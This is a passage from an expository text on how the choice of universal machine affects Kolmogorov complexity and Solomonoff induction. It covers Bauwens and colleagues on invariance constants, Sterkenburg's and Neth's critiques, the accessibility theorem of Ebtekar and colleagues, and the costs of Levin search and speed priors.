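The length of an interpreter depends on the language in which it is written. A self-interpreter, which runs programs of its own language, involves only one language but does not avoid the problem, because any universal machine can be modified to have a self-interpreter of one bit. If the input begins with 0, the modified machine runs the rest as one of its own programs. If the input begins with 1, it runs the rest on the original machine. If the original machine was $V$, the modified one prints the 1,000 coin tosses from a program of two bits.

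One could also choose the machine on physical grounds, for instance by assigning a smaller size to operations that take less energy. Size would then be a physical quantity, but one would still need a way to write physical states as strings. Müller gives the example of a box of gas, whose description could list the particles' positions before or after their velocities, in any of several number formats. A computable renaming turns each description into the others, and the complexity of the gas depends on which one we use. Choosing the machine by known physical laws would also build knowledge from past observations into it.

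These difficulties would matter less if all reasonable machines gave similar complexities. Kolmogorov doubted in 1965 that anyone could choose a machine without some arbitrariness, but he thought that reasonable candidates would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. The complexity of *War and Peace* would then be well defined for practical purposes. Levin thought that the differences might be only tens of bits for one version of his method, but that reducing them to a few bits would require a very explicit idea of naturalness. Bauwens and colleagues instead estimate the constants at 10,000 to 100,000 bits, by rough analogy with early home computers, on which an interpreter for a language such as Pascal could fit into several kilobytes.

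Some uses of complexity work only if machines disagree by no more than a few dozen bits. Bauwens and colleagues discuss a statistical test in which a string of $n$ bits with complexity $n - d$ counts as evidence against a fair coin with a p-value of $2^{-d}$. If 1,000 tosses have a complexity of 980 on one machine, the p-value is about one in a million. On a machine that assigns them 20 more bits, the p-value is 1, which is no evidence against a fair coin. Bauwens and colleagues see no practical hope of using such a test in court.

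### Further conditions on optimal machines

Bauwens and colleagues also ask whether stricter definitions would narrow the choice. Some textbooks require a reference machine only to be additively optimal, while others require it to be universal, meaning that it can simulate any machine when given a fixed prefix for that machine. Bauwens and colleagues prove that the stricter requirement yields the same complexity functions, because for every optimal machine $D$ there is a universal machine on which every string has the same complexity as on $D$.

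They first prove this for the older version of complexity, without self-delimiting programs. A program of $n$ bits that starts with $d$ zeros can be described by $d$, which takes about $2\log_2 d$ bits, followed by the other $n - d$ bits. The string that the program prints therefore has a description of about $n - d + 2\log_2 d$ bits, plus a constant. For $d = 100$, this saves about 87 bits before the constant. If $d$ is large enough, the saving exceeds the constant, so no program that starts with $d$ zeros is the shortest for any string. The designer can then replace all of these programs with those of a universal machine. This raises no string's complexity, because the shortest programs are still there, and if $d$ is large enough it lowers none, because $D$ was already optimal to within a constant.

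They prove the same result for self-delimiting programs. For example, the second section described an optimal machine whose halting programs all have even length, and some universal machine assigns every string the same complexity as that machine does. Requiring universality therefore doesn't exclude a complexity function that takes only even values.

By contrast, Wood and colleagues found that universality does exclude some priors. The two results are compatible because a prior adds up the weights of all programs for a string, while complexity depends only on the shortest one. Bauwens and colleagues report an example by J. Miller that shows this difference for programs that halt. The probability of printing a given string always has random binary digits on a universal machine, but on some optimal machines it is always an exact power of two.

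Another way to rank machines is by the constants in useful theorems. Bauwens and colleagues construct an optimal machine on which many of these constants are small. They reserve a set of ten-bit codes for instructions such as "run the rest of the input and apply the function $f$ to the result". If $f$ reverses the order of a pair, for example, the complexities of $(x, y)$ and $(y, x)$ differ by at most ten bits. The reserved codes have room for a hundred such functions. In effect, this achieves Hutter's more modest goal for one list of properties, by showing that one machine can have them all.

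The designer still chooses the functions. Suppose one of them ignores its argument and always returns the 1,000 coin tosses $S$. The machine can print the empty string with a program of at most ten bits, and ten more bits turn that program into one for $S$. $S$ then has a complexity of at most 20 bits, and all the inequalities still hold. Small constants therefore make a machine convenient for particular proofs, but they don't rule out a built-in preference for strings such as $S$.

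### Conclusions that hold on every machine

The remaining option is to stop looking for a natural machine and accept only conclusions that do not depend on which machine is chosen. Mathematicians who study complexity largely work this way already. Bauwens and colleagues call a result robust if it remains true when every complexity changes by up to a constant. The statement that every length $n$ has a string of complexity at least $n$ is not robust, but lowering the bound to $n$ minus some constant makes it robust.

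Robust results can even have exact consequences. Let $A$ be a finite set of points in three-dimensional space, and let $A_{XY}$, $A_{XZ}$ and $A_{YZ}$ be its shadows on the three coordinate planes. Then

$$|A|^2 \le |A_{XY}| \cdot |A_{XZ}| \cdot |A_{YZ}|.$$

For a cube of eight points, each shadow has four points, and both sides equal 64. The proof starts from the robust inequality that twice the complexity of a triple of strings is at most the sum of the complexities of its three pairs, plus a term that grows like the logarithm of their length. It then applies this inequality to an incompressible list of $N$ points from $A$. The list has complexity about $N\log_2|A|$, and each list of shadow points has complexity at most about $N$ times the logarithm of that shadow's size. Dividing by $N$ and letting $N$ grow removes the logarithmic term and every constant that depends on the machine.

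McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, discuss a theory that applies the same rule to physics and personal experience. McQueen, a philosopher, defends the ordinary view that there is an external physical world, while Müller defends what he calls algorithmic idealism, in which the basic facts are the momentary states of observers, written as strings of bits. The chance that an observer in state $x$ next receives a given bit is the rescaled Solomonoff probability of that bit after $x$. Defining this probability normally requires choosing a universal machine, but the theory's claims are limited to statements that hold for every such machine. The claims must also stay the same when the states are re-encoded by any of a class of computable renamings, which includes exchanging all 0s and 1s. Müller had earlier argued that nobody could eliminate the ambiguity of renaming.

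McQueen and Müller add that the machine must stay fixed as the string grows. Otherwise even convergence would fail, because after $n$ zeros one could always switch to a machine built to predict a 1 next, like the machine behind $B$ with $n$ in place of 20.

The table applies the rule to claims from the previous sections.

| Claim | Does it hold on every universal machine? |
|---|---|
| This string has a complexity below 100 bits | no |
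| The complexity per bit of this infinite sequence tends to zero | yes, if it holds on one |
| If the source is computable, forecasts approach the true probabilities | yes, with probability one |
| After these twenty bits, a 1 is more likely than a 0 | no |
| This policy has a higher Legg–Hutter score than that one | no, if they ever act differently |
| In some computable environment, AIXI never becomes optimal | yes |

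The remaining results are mostly about limits, or hold only up to a constant factor. McQueen and Müller acknowledge that the theory does not quite provide concrete numbers. They compare this to approximation methods in physics that work when some quantity is small, although nobody defines exactly how small it must be.

This makes it hard to apply the theory to a single case. Müller uses it to answer a puzzle about Boltzmann brains, which random fluctuations assemble for a moment, with false memories. Some cosmological models imply that they vastly outnumber ordinary observers. Müller argues that an observer should still expect experience to continue as usual, because an orderly continuation is much more compressible than a sudden dissolution into chaos. But, as with any finite string, some universal machine makes even the chaotic continuation almost certain. The argument therefore works only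 if the observer's state is long enough that the choice of machine no longer matters, and the required length depends on the machine. Müller relies on a human state containing a very large amount of information, which is enough for machines with moderate compiler constants but not for all machines. McQueen objects on other grounds, questioning what the probabilities refer to and how much information a Boltzmann brain's state would contain about its surroundings.

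The rule supports even fewer conclusions for an agent. It allows the general warning that AIXI explores too little in some environments, but it can't be used to choose a particular action, because a dogmatic prior can favour a different one. An agent that has to act now can't wait for a conclusion that holds for every reference machine, so its designer has to choose a machine anyway.

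## Whether a preference for short programs can be justified

A designer who has to choose a machine might still hope to defend the general policy of giving short programs more weight than long ones. Rathmanner and Hutter make a very strong claim for this policy, saying one can argue that Solomonoff solved the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference. They compare his prior to Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, whose axioms let mathematicians formulate all of mathematics. The prior would likewise be a single framework for every problem of learning from evidence, with Occam's razor built in.

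### The case for an objective razor

Rathmanner and Hutter argue that no-free-lunch theorems do not rule out such a framework, because the theorems treat every possible data set as equally likely, an assumption the two find absurd. Someone who has seen only black ravens does not think the next one is as likely to be white as black. In their view, the world is full of structure, and a learner that favours short programs can exploit it without being told in advance what kind to look for. As evidence, they mention that programs that compress images by finding simple recursive patterns work particularly well on natural scenery. They also cite a count of whole numbers on the web, in which numbers with short descriptions were common.

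They also say the prior can confirm general laws. Suppose a statistician places a uniform prior between 0 and 1 on the proportion of ravens that are black. A proportion of exactly 1 then has a prior probability of zero, and no number of black ravens can raise it. The Solomonoff prior gives positive weight to the hypothesis that all ravens are black. If a computable source generates the observations and never produces a raven of another colour, the probability of that hypothesis approaches one.

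The argument from structure is inductive, because the compressed images and the counted numbers all come from the past. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge the charge, which goes back to David Hume, that such reasoning is circular. The argument from ravens avoids this problem, but it does not depend on preferring short programs. The law gains probability because its prior weight is above zero, and it would still gain probability if that weight were a thousand times smaller.

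### Positive weight without short programs

Sterkenburg turns this observation into a general objection. Solomonoff's predictors are distinctive because they converge to the truth for every computable source, and the proof uses only dominance, which every universal mixture has whatever its weights. He thinks Occam's razor adds nothing to this explanation. In the three-program example from the first section, a designer could reverse the weights, giving 64 parts to the 9-bit program and 1 part to the 3-bit program. If the data were 0s forever, the learner's total loss would be $\log_2 81$, or about 6.3 bits, instead of about 0.3, but it would still learn the sequence.

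A defender of the razor can point out that some preference for short programs is unavoidable on every machine. The weights sum to at most one, so no more than 1,000 hypotheses can each have a weight of 1/1,000 or more. Since there are infinitely many programs but only finitely many of each length, the weights must shrink towards zero as programs get longer, and nobody could reverse them for all programs. But this is equally true of the machine with 1,000 coin tosses built in, and it doesn't determine which of two particular programs should have more weight.

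A program's weight need not be determined by its length. So far the universal machines have read fair coin tosses. According to Sterkenburg, one can replace the fair coin with any computable source of random bits that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability, and the universal machines still produce exactly the same set of priors. If the coin lands on 0 nine times in ten, for example, the ten-bit program 0000000000 has a probability of $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 per cent, while the two-bit program 11 has a probability of 1 per cent. Every Solomonoff prior can therefore also be described in a way that lets long programs outweigh short ones. This also weakens the derivation of the razor from equal weights for all bit strings of the same length, because nothing in the theory requires those weights to be equal.

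The word "simple" has a similar problem. Any probability assignment corresponds to a code in which likelier strings have shorter codewords. For example, a string with probability 1/8 gets a three-bit codeword. So a learner that strongly expects twenty 0s followed by 1s also prefers simple sequences, if simplicity is measured by a code that gives this sequence a very short codeword. Ebtekar and colleagues, who defend universal induction, agree that "simplicity" seems to cover any preference a learner might have.

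### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam's argument against Carnap, mentioned in the first section, concerns whether anyone could use a universal predictor. Sterkenburg presents it as a conflict between two demands. A universal method should eventually predict every sequence that a program can print, and it should be computable, since otherwise it is hardly a method.

No predictor meets both demands. For any computable predictor, there is a program that writes, at each step, a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. The predictor has a log loss of at least one bit at every step on this sequence, while another predictor that runs the program has none, so the first predictor's regret grows without limit.

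One example is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century. After $n$ bits, $k of which were 1s, the rule assigns probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$ to the next bit being a 1. If the program writes a 0 whenever the rule gives 0 and 1 equal probability, its output begins as follows.

| Step | Forecast for 0 | Forecast for 1 | Bit written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
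| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3/5 | 2/5 | 1 |

The result is 010101…, a pattern simple enough for a child to continue, but Laplace's rule never learns it. A designer can add this pattern to the rule as another hypothesis, but the improved predictor is also computable, so the same procedure produces a new sequence that it fails to predict.

The Solomonoff prior avoids this conflict only because no program can compute its forecasts. Giving the predictor more computing power than any program has does not resolve the conflict. If the predictor could consult an oracle that decides whether any given program halts, the class of sequences to predict would naturally include those that a program with the same oracle can print, and the argument would apply again. Sterkenburg notes that this happens at every level of the standard hierarchy of uncomputable problems. He concludes that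 the theory has shown a universal prediction method to be impossible, rather than coming close to one.

### Neth's dilemma

The two main complaints about Solomonoff induction are that different machines give different priors and that these priors are uncomputable. Defenders usually reply to the first that the priors converge as data accumulate, and to the second that one can approximate them. Neth argues that these replies conflict, and Sterkenburg endorses the reasoning. The convergence theorem requires each prior to give positive weight to everything the other considers possible. Computable approximations can fail this condition because, by Putnam's argument, every computable predictor gives zero probability to some computable sequence, and two approximations can exclude different sequences.

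The three-program example illustrates the conflict. Suppose two designers approximate the ideal by keeping only programs of up to 8 bits, plus a fair coin in case these all fail. On the first designer's machine, the program that repeats 0001 has 5 bits and the program that prints 0001 and then 1s has 9. On the second designer's machine, these lengths are swapped. The data are 0001 repeated forever. The first learner soon predicts each bit with near certainty. The second has no program for this sequence, and the fifth bit rules out its last remaining program, so it gives every later bit a probability of one half. Without the 8-bit limit, both learners would have kept the correct program and come to agree.

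Raising the limit fixes this case, but Putnam's argument produces another for any limit, even one that grows with the data by a computable rule. The designers could agree in advance on which sequences to exclude, but that would be a substantive assumption about the world, which a universal prior was supposed to avoid. Defenders might answer that the learner's real prior is the ideal one and that the approximation is only a way of calculating it. They would then have to explain how a physical system could have a prior it can't compute. However, Neth's argument shows only that agreement isn't guaranteed. Two large approximations may well agree on most of the patterns people care about.

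Rathmanner and Hutter defend using an unattainable ideal by comparing it to chess. Perfect play requires searching the whole tree of possible games, which no computer will ever do, but programs that search a small part of the tree beat the world champion. They say it makes little practical difference whether an ideal is uncomputable or just far beyond any computer's reach. However, perfect play assigns one value to each chess position, whereas there is a different Solomonoff prior for every universal machine. Sterkenburg points out that any computable predictor, even Laplace's rule, counts as an approximation of at least one of these priors, because one can design a universal machine on which that predictor is the only program that runs within the chosen limits on time and program length. Without a reason to prefer some machine, the advice to approximate the ideal amounts to including as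 many hypotheses as possible, and Sterkenburg questions whether all the mathematics was needed to reach that advice.

### Why experience cannot supply the first bias

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a learner that starts with no bias cannot justify preferring a reference machine on the grounds that its bias has worked before. They treat learning which bias to use as a learning problem too, so the counting argument from the first section applies to it.

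For example, suppose a learner faces three problems in a row, and the answer to each is one of the four functions from $\{0,1\}$ to $\{0,1\}$. There are $4^3 = 64$ possible series of answers. If the first two answers are both the identity function, four series remain, one for each possible third answer. The learner has seen both earlier answers in full and still has no reason to expect the identity again. For the functions on 19 numbers in the first section, about $2 \times 10^{24}$ answers to the next problem would remain possible, however many problems the learner had already solved.

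Evolution produced good learners from ancestors that knew nothing, but it still needed an initial bias. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an endless population of creatures, each born with a fixed function on the 19 numbers. Every day brings one number, and only creatures that map it to itself survive. After days with the numbers 4, 8 and 11, all survivors map these three to themselves. But if the original population contained every function equally often, only one survivor in 19 also maps a fourth number to itself. Selection removes creatures exactly as a Bayesian update removes hypotheses, and the initial population corresponds to the prior. In a more realistic population, molecules would have assembled into simple mechanisms more often than into complicated ones, so the population would have had a bias from the beginning, which selection could improve on.

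The argument also applies to the evidence from compressed images. Ebtekar and colleagues make the same objection to a recent defence of simplicity that relies on the success of short descriptions with real data sets. Short descriptions have worked well on these data, but a learner needs a bias to conclude that they will continue to do so.

### Background knowledge in front of the data

But no actual learner starts from nothing. A person making a forecast today knows a great deal, so one can try to replace the arbitrary machine with what the learner already knows. The simplest way, which Rathmanner and Hutter suggest, is to put this knowledge before the data so that the learner reads it first. This fits their view that a probability depends on a person's whole history. In their example, Fred and Scott each draw 70 balls from an urn with replacement. Fred draws 50 white and 20 black, and Scott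 draws 30 white and 40 black. Fred should then estimate the ratio of white to black at about 5 to 2, and Scott at about 3 to 4.

A long prefix rules out many strange hypotheses before the real data begin. The learner that expected a 1 after twenty 0s would stop expecting it if the prefix included one earlier run of twenty-one 0s in the same position. But this works only if the designer chooses the machine without regard to the prefix, because for any finite prefix and any continuation of it, some universal machine makes that continuation nearly certain. Unlike Fred and Scott, who can settle their disagreement by pooling their draws, two learners with different machines may still disagree after reading the same prefix.

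### Accessibility in place of simplicity

Ebtekar and colleagues make background knowledge part of the reference machine. They ask how accessible a predictor is to a particular learner, an idea they take from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, and give up the search for an absolute notion of simplicity. They measure accessibility by the length of the shortest instruction that leads the learner to the predictor.

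Their example is the text of *Hamlet*. A reader who knows only the alphabet needs the whole play written out. A reader with a decompression program can use a compressed file, one with an internet connection needs only a command of a few dozen characters, and one who owns the play needs only its title. They use the term "information vantage point" for everything a learner can draw on in this way.

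Extra material helps only if a short instruction can pick out the useful part. Jorge Luis Borges imagined a library that contains every possible 410-page book. Its books include the text of next year's newspapers, but directions for finding that text would be as long as the text itself.

Ebtekar and colleagues give the reference machine $U$ a second input tape that holds an endless string $q$. The string contains the learner's background information, such as a copy of the web, and a program can look up any part of it. The learner's prior, $M^q(x)$, is the probability that $U$ produces output beginning with $x$ when it runs a random program that can consult $q$. If $q$ contains a Python interpreter, a Python program needs only a short extra instruction to locate the interpreter. They conclude that the choice of $U$ no longer matters much, because a learner with access to a more suitable machine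 will have it in $q$.

Putting information in $q$ has a different effect from putting it in front of the data. If the learner reads $n$ 0s as data, the probability it gives to a 1 next approaches zero as $n$ grows. If the 0s are in $q$ instead, this probability stays above some fixed positive number for every $n$, because the learner has not yet seen any data that contradicts the simple rule "always predict 1".

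The choice of method depends on whether the goal is to limit total regret or regret in each episode. Suppose a learner faces 100 episodes and a rival has an advantage of at most 50 bits. A learner that treats earlier episodes as data loses at most 50 bits more than the rival in total. One that starts afresh each time, with the earlier episodes in $q$, loses at most 50 bits more in each episode, but its total regret could reach 5,000 bits. What the learner knows therefore does not determine its next forecast on its own, because the designer must also decide whether to supply that knowledge as data or in $q$.

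### A limit on how much a rival can gain

The main theorem of Ebtekar and colleagues compares the learner with any rival whose code is a string $p$. Write $\mu_p(x)$ for the probability that the rival gives to the data $x$, and $M^{p,q}$ for the prior of a learner that can consult both $p$ and $q$. The information that $p$ holds about $x$ beyond $q$ is

$$I^q(p:x) = \log_2 \frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)}.$$

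This is the number of bits by which the learner's loss on $x$ would fall if it could read the rival's code as well. The theorem limits the learner's regret to this quantity plus a constant $c$ that depends only on $U$:

$$\log_2\frac{\mu_p(x)}{M^q(x)} \le I^q(p:x) + c.$$

The proof takes three steps. A learner that could read only $p$ would do nearly as well as the rival, since a fixed instruction tells it to run the code it finds there. One can therefore replace $\mu_p$ with $M^p$ at the cost of a constant. The remaining expression splits into two parts:

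$$\log_2\frac{M^p(x)}{M^q(x)} = \log_2\frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)} - \log_2\frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^p(x)}.$$

The first part is $I^q(p:x)$. The part after the minus sign measures how much $q$ would help a learner that already has $p$. It can't be negative, up to a constant, because a learner can ignore a string that doesn't help. Dropping it gives the theorem.

Suppose the data are the 1,000 coin tosses $S$ from the second section, and $q$ contains no information about them. One rival has $S$ written into its code and predicts every toss with certainty. Another has 1,000 unrelated coin tosses in its code, never uses them, and gives every bit a probability of one half. The figures below are in bits and omit constants.

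| Rival's code contains | Rival's loss | Learner's loss | Regret | Information about $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the 1,000 tosses $S$ | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 unrelated tosses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

An older bound uses only the length of the rival's code, so it would allow a regret of about 1,000 bits against either rival. The new theorem allows that much regret only against the rival that had the answers. If $S$ were also in $q$, as one of 1,024 files that a program can select by number, the learner would need about 10 bits to find it, so the first rival's advantage would shrink to about 10 bits.

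A second theorem shows that nobody can create such an advantage without information about the data. Suppose that a program of $r$ bits generates the rival's code, using $q$ and unlimited random bits. On average, the code holds at most about $r$ bits of information about the data beyond what $q$ provides. The proof also implies that the chance of exceeding this limit by 20 bits is at most about one in a million. If an engineer who has never seen $S$ puts 1,000 random bits into a predictor, the probability that all of them match $S$ is $2^{-1000}$.

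### What the theorem leaves open

The guarantee applies to log loss, under which a learner can protect itself by giving cautious forecasts, but it fails if one counts wrong guesses instead. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that Putnam's procedure, applied to $M^q$, produces a sequence on which the learner guesses every bit wrong. Over 1,000 bits, the learner makes 1,000 mistakes, while either "always guess 0" or "always guess 1" makes at most 500. Both rules have very short code with almost no information about the sequence, so the theorem would allow only a small difference if it covered wrong guesses. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that such a sequence seems unnatural because no program can print it, and they leave a more general bound to future work.

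The constant $c$ does not depend on the rival, the data or the learner's information, and Ebtekar and colleagues suggest choosing $U$ to make it small. However, a machine with a small constant can still have a built-in preference for $S$, as the previous section showed. Suppose everyone adopted the machine $V$, which prints $S$ if the first bit of its program is 0. The learner on $V$ gives $S$ a probability of at least one half, whatever $q$ contains. No rival can then have more than about one bit of information about $S$ that the learner lacks. The theorem also holds on $V$ with constants only slightly larger than on $U$, so it gives no reason to prefer $U$ to $V$. A small constant is also less reassuring for an agent that acts, since a difference of 4 bits was enough to keep the dogmatic agent at the wrong lever forever.

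Ebtekar and colleagues recognise that the vantage point includes the whole machine, not just $q$. They propose that people settle on a shared $U$ as a Schelling point, an option that stands out enough to be chosen without negotiation. People differ in what they know but have much in common, and each can keep a preferred language by storing its interpreter in $q$. They add that physics could guide the choice of $U$, but a machine based on known physical laws already incorporates past observations, as the previous section explained. The agreement would thus rest on what people already share, including their sense of which languages are ordinary.

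Once people have agreed on an ordinary $U$, the scheme limits how much harm a bad entry in $q$ can do. Suppose $q$ contains a file with a description of twenty 0s followed by 1s forever, and a program needs 10 bits to find and print that sequence. The sequence then has a weight of about 1/1,024, compared with 1/32 for long runs of 0s in the earlier example. After twenty 0s, the learner assigns it a probability of about 3 per cent, compared with 97 per cent when the sequence was built into the machine.

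Whether all this justifies the bias depends on what "accessible" means. If it means only that a predictor has a short program on $U$ with the help of $q$, the guarantee is close to a restatement of the weights. Every mixture, including the one that expects a 1 after twenty 0s, has low regret against the hypotheses to which it gives most weight. The theorem is more informative if short programs describe what people can build. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that they do, on the premise that all physical processes, including the thinking of engineers, are computable. An engineer is then a kind of program that can pass on the information she has from her own vantage point but can't create more.

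Unlike the argument by Rathmanner and Hutter, this one includes no claim that the world is simple. Its conclusion is only that, by the theorem, no predictor people can build will do much better than $M^q$. Sterkenburg discusses the general strategy and traces it to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who accepted that nobody could prove induction reliable and tried to show instead that it would succeed if any method could. Sterkenburg objects that an uncomputable learner such as $M^q$ is not among the methods anyone can use. A predictor people can build may do far worse than $M^q$.

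The result is still useful as an upper limit. Ebtekar and colleagues mention image classifiers that tell water birds from land birds by whether the background contains water. If $M^q$ would make the same mistake after the same training, a better algorithm would not help, and the designers would need to supply more data or assumptions. If $M^q$ would avoid the mistake, a better algorithm might help. Nobody can run $M^q$, so the designers would have to reason about what it would do.

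### The subjective Bayesian view

Subjective Bayesians consider the search for a justification misguided. Sterkenburg describes this as the established position among Bayesians and traces it to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. On this view, rationality requires a person to keep their probabilities consistent with one another and update them on the evidence. It does not determine the prior, which expresses assumptions that suit some circumstances and not others. A person who uses the Solomonoff prior of a particular machine has made such assumptions and need not prove that they are the only reasonable ones.

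This removes the demand for a natural machine, but also most grounds for criticising an unnatural one. The prior that expects a 1 after twenty 0s and the dogmatic prior can both satisfy every rule of consistency once their probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. A subjective Bayesian can say that almost nobody holds such beliefs and that anyone who does will probably lose money, but this judgement comes from the Bayesian's own prior.

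Sterkenburg concludes that, since every learner that can be built has restrictive assumptions, its designers should identify those assumptions and the kinds of data they suit. He applies this to a finding that some neural networks favour functions with short descriptions under a common compression method. He says the finding may be important, but that calling the preference an approximation of Solomonoff's prior adds little, because the next step is to ask where the preference helps and where it fails.

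## How limits on computing time add a bias

Some of the assumptions that Sterkenburg wants designers to identify lie outside the prior. A learner with finite time can't examine every program, so its answers also depend on which programs it tries first and how long it runs each one. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a similar difference in statistics. A Bayesian states a bias at the start, in the prior, while a statistician who tests one hypothesis after another introduces it gradually, by choosing what to test next. They argue that only a learner with unlimited resources can commit to a universal prior in advance. Their measure of accessibility doesn't account for computing time, and they remark that with infinite computation perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer, the neural network design behind current language models.

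### Levin search

In 1973 Levin published a search method that uses program length to set the order in which programs are tried. It applies to problems whose solutions a program can check, such as finding the factors of a large number. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2002) describes the method as a series of rounds. Each round is limited to $T$ steps, and every program $p$ may use up to $2^{-\text{length}(p)}\,T$ of them, including the steps spent checking its output. If no output passes the check, $T$ doubles and the next round begins. The fractions $2^{-\text{length}(p)}$ add up to at most one by Kraft's inequality, so a round never takes more than $T$ steps.

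Suppose a program of length $l$ produces a solution that passes the check after $t$ steps. Its share of the budget $T$ is large enough once $T$ reaches $2^l t$. The budget doubles each round, so the successful round takes fewer than $2 \times 2^l t$ steps, and so do all the earlier rounds combined. The whole search therefore takes fewer than $4 \times 2^l t$ steps.

The order depends on running time as well as length. Take the 5-bit program from the first section that repeats 0001 and the 9-bit program that prints 0001 and then 1s. Suppose the shorter one needs 1,024 steps because it does a long calculation before printing, while the longer one needs 16. A search for a program that prints 0001 reaches the 5-bit program when the budget is $2^5 \times 1{,}024 = 32{,}768$ steps, but the 9-bit program at $2^9 \times 16 = 8{,}192$. If no other program succeeds earlier, the search stops at the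 9-bit program, which predicts a 1 next.

### What ten bits cost

If a different reference machine shortens the required program from 30 bits to 20 without changing its running time, the search becomes $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times faster. If the program runs for 1,000 steps and the computer performs a billion steps per second, $2^l t$ steps take about 18 minutes at 30 bits and about one second at 20.

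Those ten bits add at most ten bits to a predictor's total log loss, however long the data. But an additive constant in complexity multiplies search time, and the compiler constants of ordinary languages can be far larger than ten bits. A constant of 200 bits could multiply the time by about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$. Schmidhuber estimated that a computer with the mass of the Sun, working at the physical limits of computation, might need less than a minute to find a 200-bit program that runs for $10^{20}$ steps. He expected 300-bit programs of this kind to stay out of reach for centuries.

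The reference machine also affects $t$. The invariance theorem limits differences in program length but not in running time, and a machine that simulates another may need many steps for each step it simulates.

In the usual theory of algorithms, Levin search still counts as optimal. If the best program for a class of problems takes $f(k)$ steps on a problem of size $k$, the search takes at most a constant multiple of that. But the constant includes $2^l$, and Schmidhuber quotes Levin as saying, "Only math nerds would consider $2^{500}$ finite." Hutter later reduced the multiplicative factor to below 5 with a method that also searches for proofs of how fast programs run. The proof search adds a fixed amount of time for each class of problems, which may also be enormous.

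### The speed prior

Levin search uses running time to decide what to try, but a designer can also build it into the prior. Schmidhuber proposed such a speed prior in 2002. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analysed it alongside a variant of their own,

$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} \frac{2^{-\text{length}(p)}}{t(p,x)},$$

where $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that program $p$ takes to print $x$. Doubling the running time costs a program as much weight as one extra bit. Schmidhuber's original, $S_{\text{Fast}}$, is the same sum up to a constant factor, but with $2^{-2\,\text{length}(p)}$ in the numerator, so each extra bit divides the weight by four.

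The table compares forecasts after the data 0001, using only the 5-bit and 9-bit programs and assuming that they take 1,024 and 16 steps to print five bits.

| Prior | Weight of the slow 5-bit program | Weight of the fast 9-bit program | Probability of a 1 next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff prior | $2^{-5}$ | $2^{-9}$ | 6% |
| $S_{Kt}$ | $2^{-15}$ | $2^{-13}$ | 80% |
| $S_{\text{Fast}}$ | $2^{-20}$ | $2^{-22}$ | 20% |

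If both programs took equally long, $S_{Kt}$ would make the same forecast as the Solomonoff prior. The forecasts differ when a short, slow program and a longer, faster one both fit the data but predict different things. The two speed priors also give different forecasts in this case, because they weight running time differently relative to program length.

Under $S_{Kt}$, all strings that no program can print within $t$ steps have a combined weight of at most $1/t$. This is because every term for such a string has a running time above $t$ in the denominator, and by Kraft's inequality the numerators sum to at most one. Strings that need more than a million steps therefore have a combined weight of less than one millionth. Under the Solomonoff prior, by contrast, a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 however long it runs.

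Penalising computing time can stop the learner from recognising a simple pattern. Suppose the fastest program for some sequence needs four times as many steps for each further bit. Its weight under $S_{Kt}$ then falls by a factor of four per bit, while the weight of a program that copies out the data falls by a factor of only about two. The copying programs soon outweigh it, and they give equal weight to both possible next bits. A learner using the Solomonoff prior would learn the same sequence.

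Filan and colleagues prove that both speed priors predict well on sequences that a program can print in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length. Each prior's errors over $n$ bits grow at most like $\log n$, whereas the Solomonoff prior makes only finitely many errors. $S_{Kt}$ also predicts well on random sources whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time. The researchers found no such guarantee for $S_{\text{Fast}}$ and suspect that none holds.

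Both speed priors are computable, but the procedures that Filan and colleagues give take exponential time for $S_{\text{Fast}}$ and doubly exponential time for $S_{Kt}$ in the worst case. They also prove that no polynomial-time procedure can approximate either prior closely. If one could, Putnam's construction could be used with it to generate, in polynomial time, a sequence on which the approximation errs at every step, which would contradict the bound on errors. Putnam's conflict therefore remains even when the class of sequences is limited to those a fast program can print, because the predictor for that class isn't fast.

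### Bias-optimal search

Levin search works with any probabilities $P(p)$ in place of $2^{-\text{length}(p)}$. Schmidhuber calls a search bias-optimal if, within any total time $T$, it solves every problem that has a solution $p$ taking no more than its share $P(p)\,T$ of that time to create and test. A search is $n$-bias-optimal if it guarantees this only for solutions that take no more than $P(p)\,T/n$. With $n = 8$, if a problem has a solution that has a probability of 1/1,000 and takes one second to create and test, the search must solve the problem within 8,000 seconds.

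*The New AI* notes that bias-optimality, unlike asymptotic optimality, does not ignore huge constant slowdowns. But it judges a search only relative to the distribution $P$ over programs that the search uses. If $P$ gives the right program a probability of $2^{-300}$, a bias-optimal search may run for longer than the age of the universe without finding it.

The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) tries to improve $P$ by working through a series of tasks. It permanently stores each program that solves a task. On the next task, it spends half its time on extensions of the latest successful program and half on new programs, which can call or copy anything in storage. A call requires only enough instructions to compute the stored program's address. If an earlier solution has 100 bits and a call takes 15, a program that calls the solution is 85 bits shorter than one that writes it out again.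 But as storage fills up, addresses get longer and useful pieces become harder to find.

New programs can also raise the probabilities of the instructions that follow, so the search can change the order in which it tries programs. Schmidhuber tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks has $2^n - 1$ moves, more than a billion for 30 disks, but a short recursive program can generate it.

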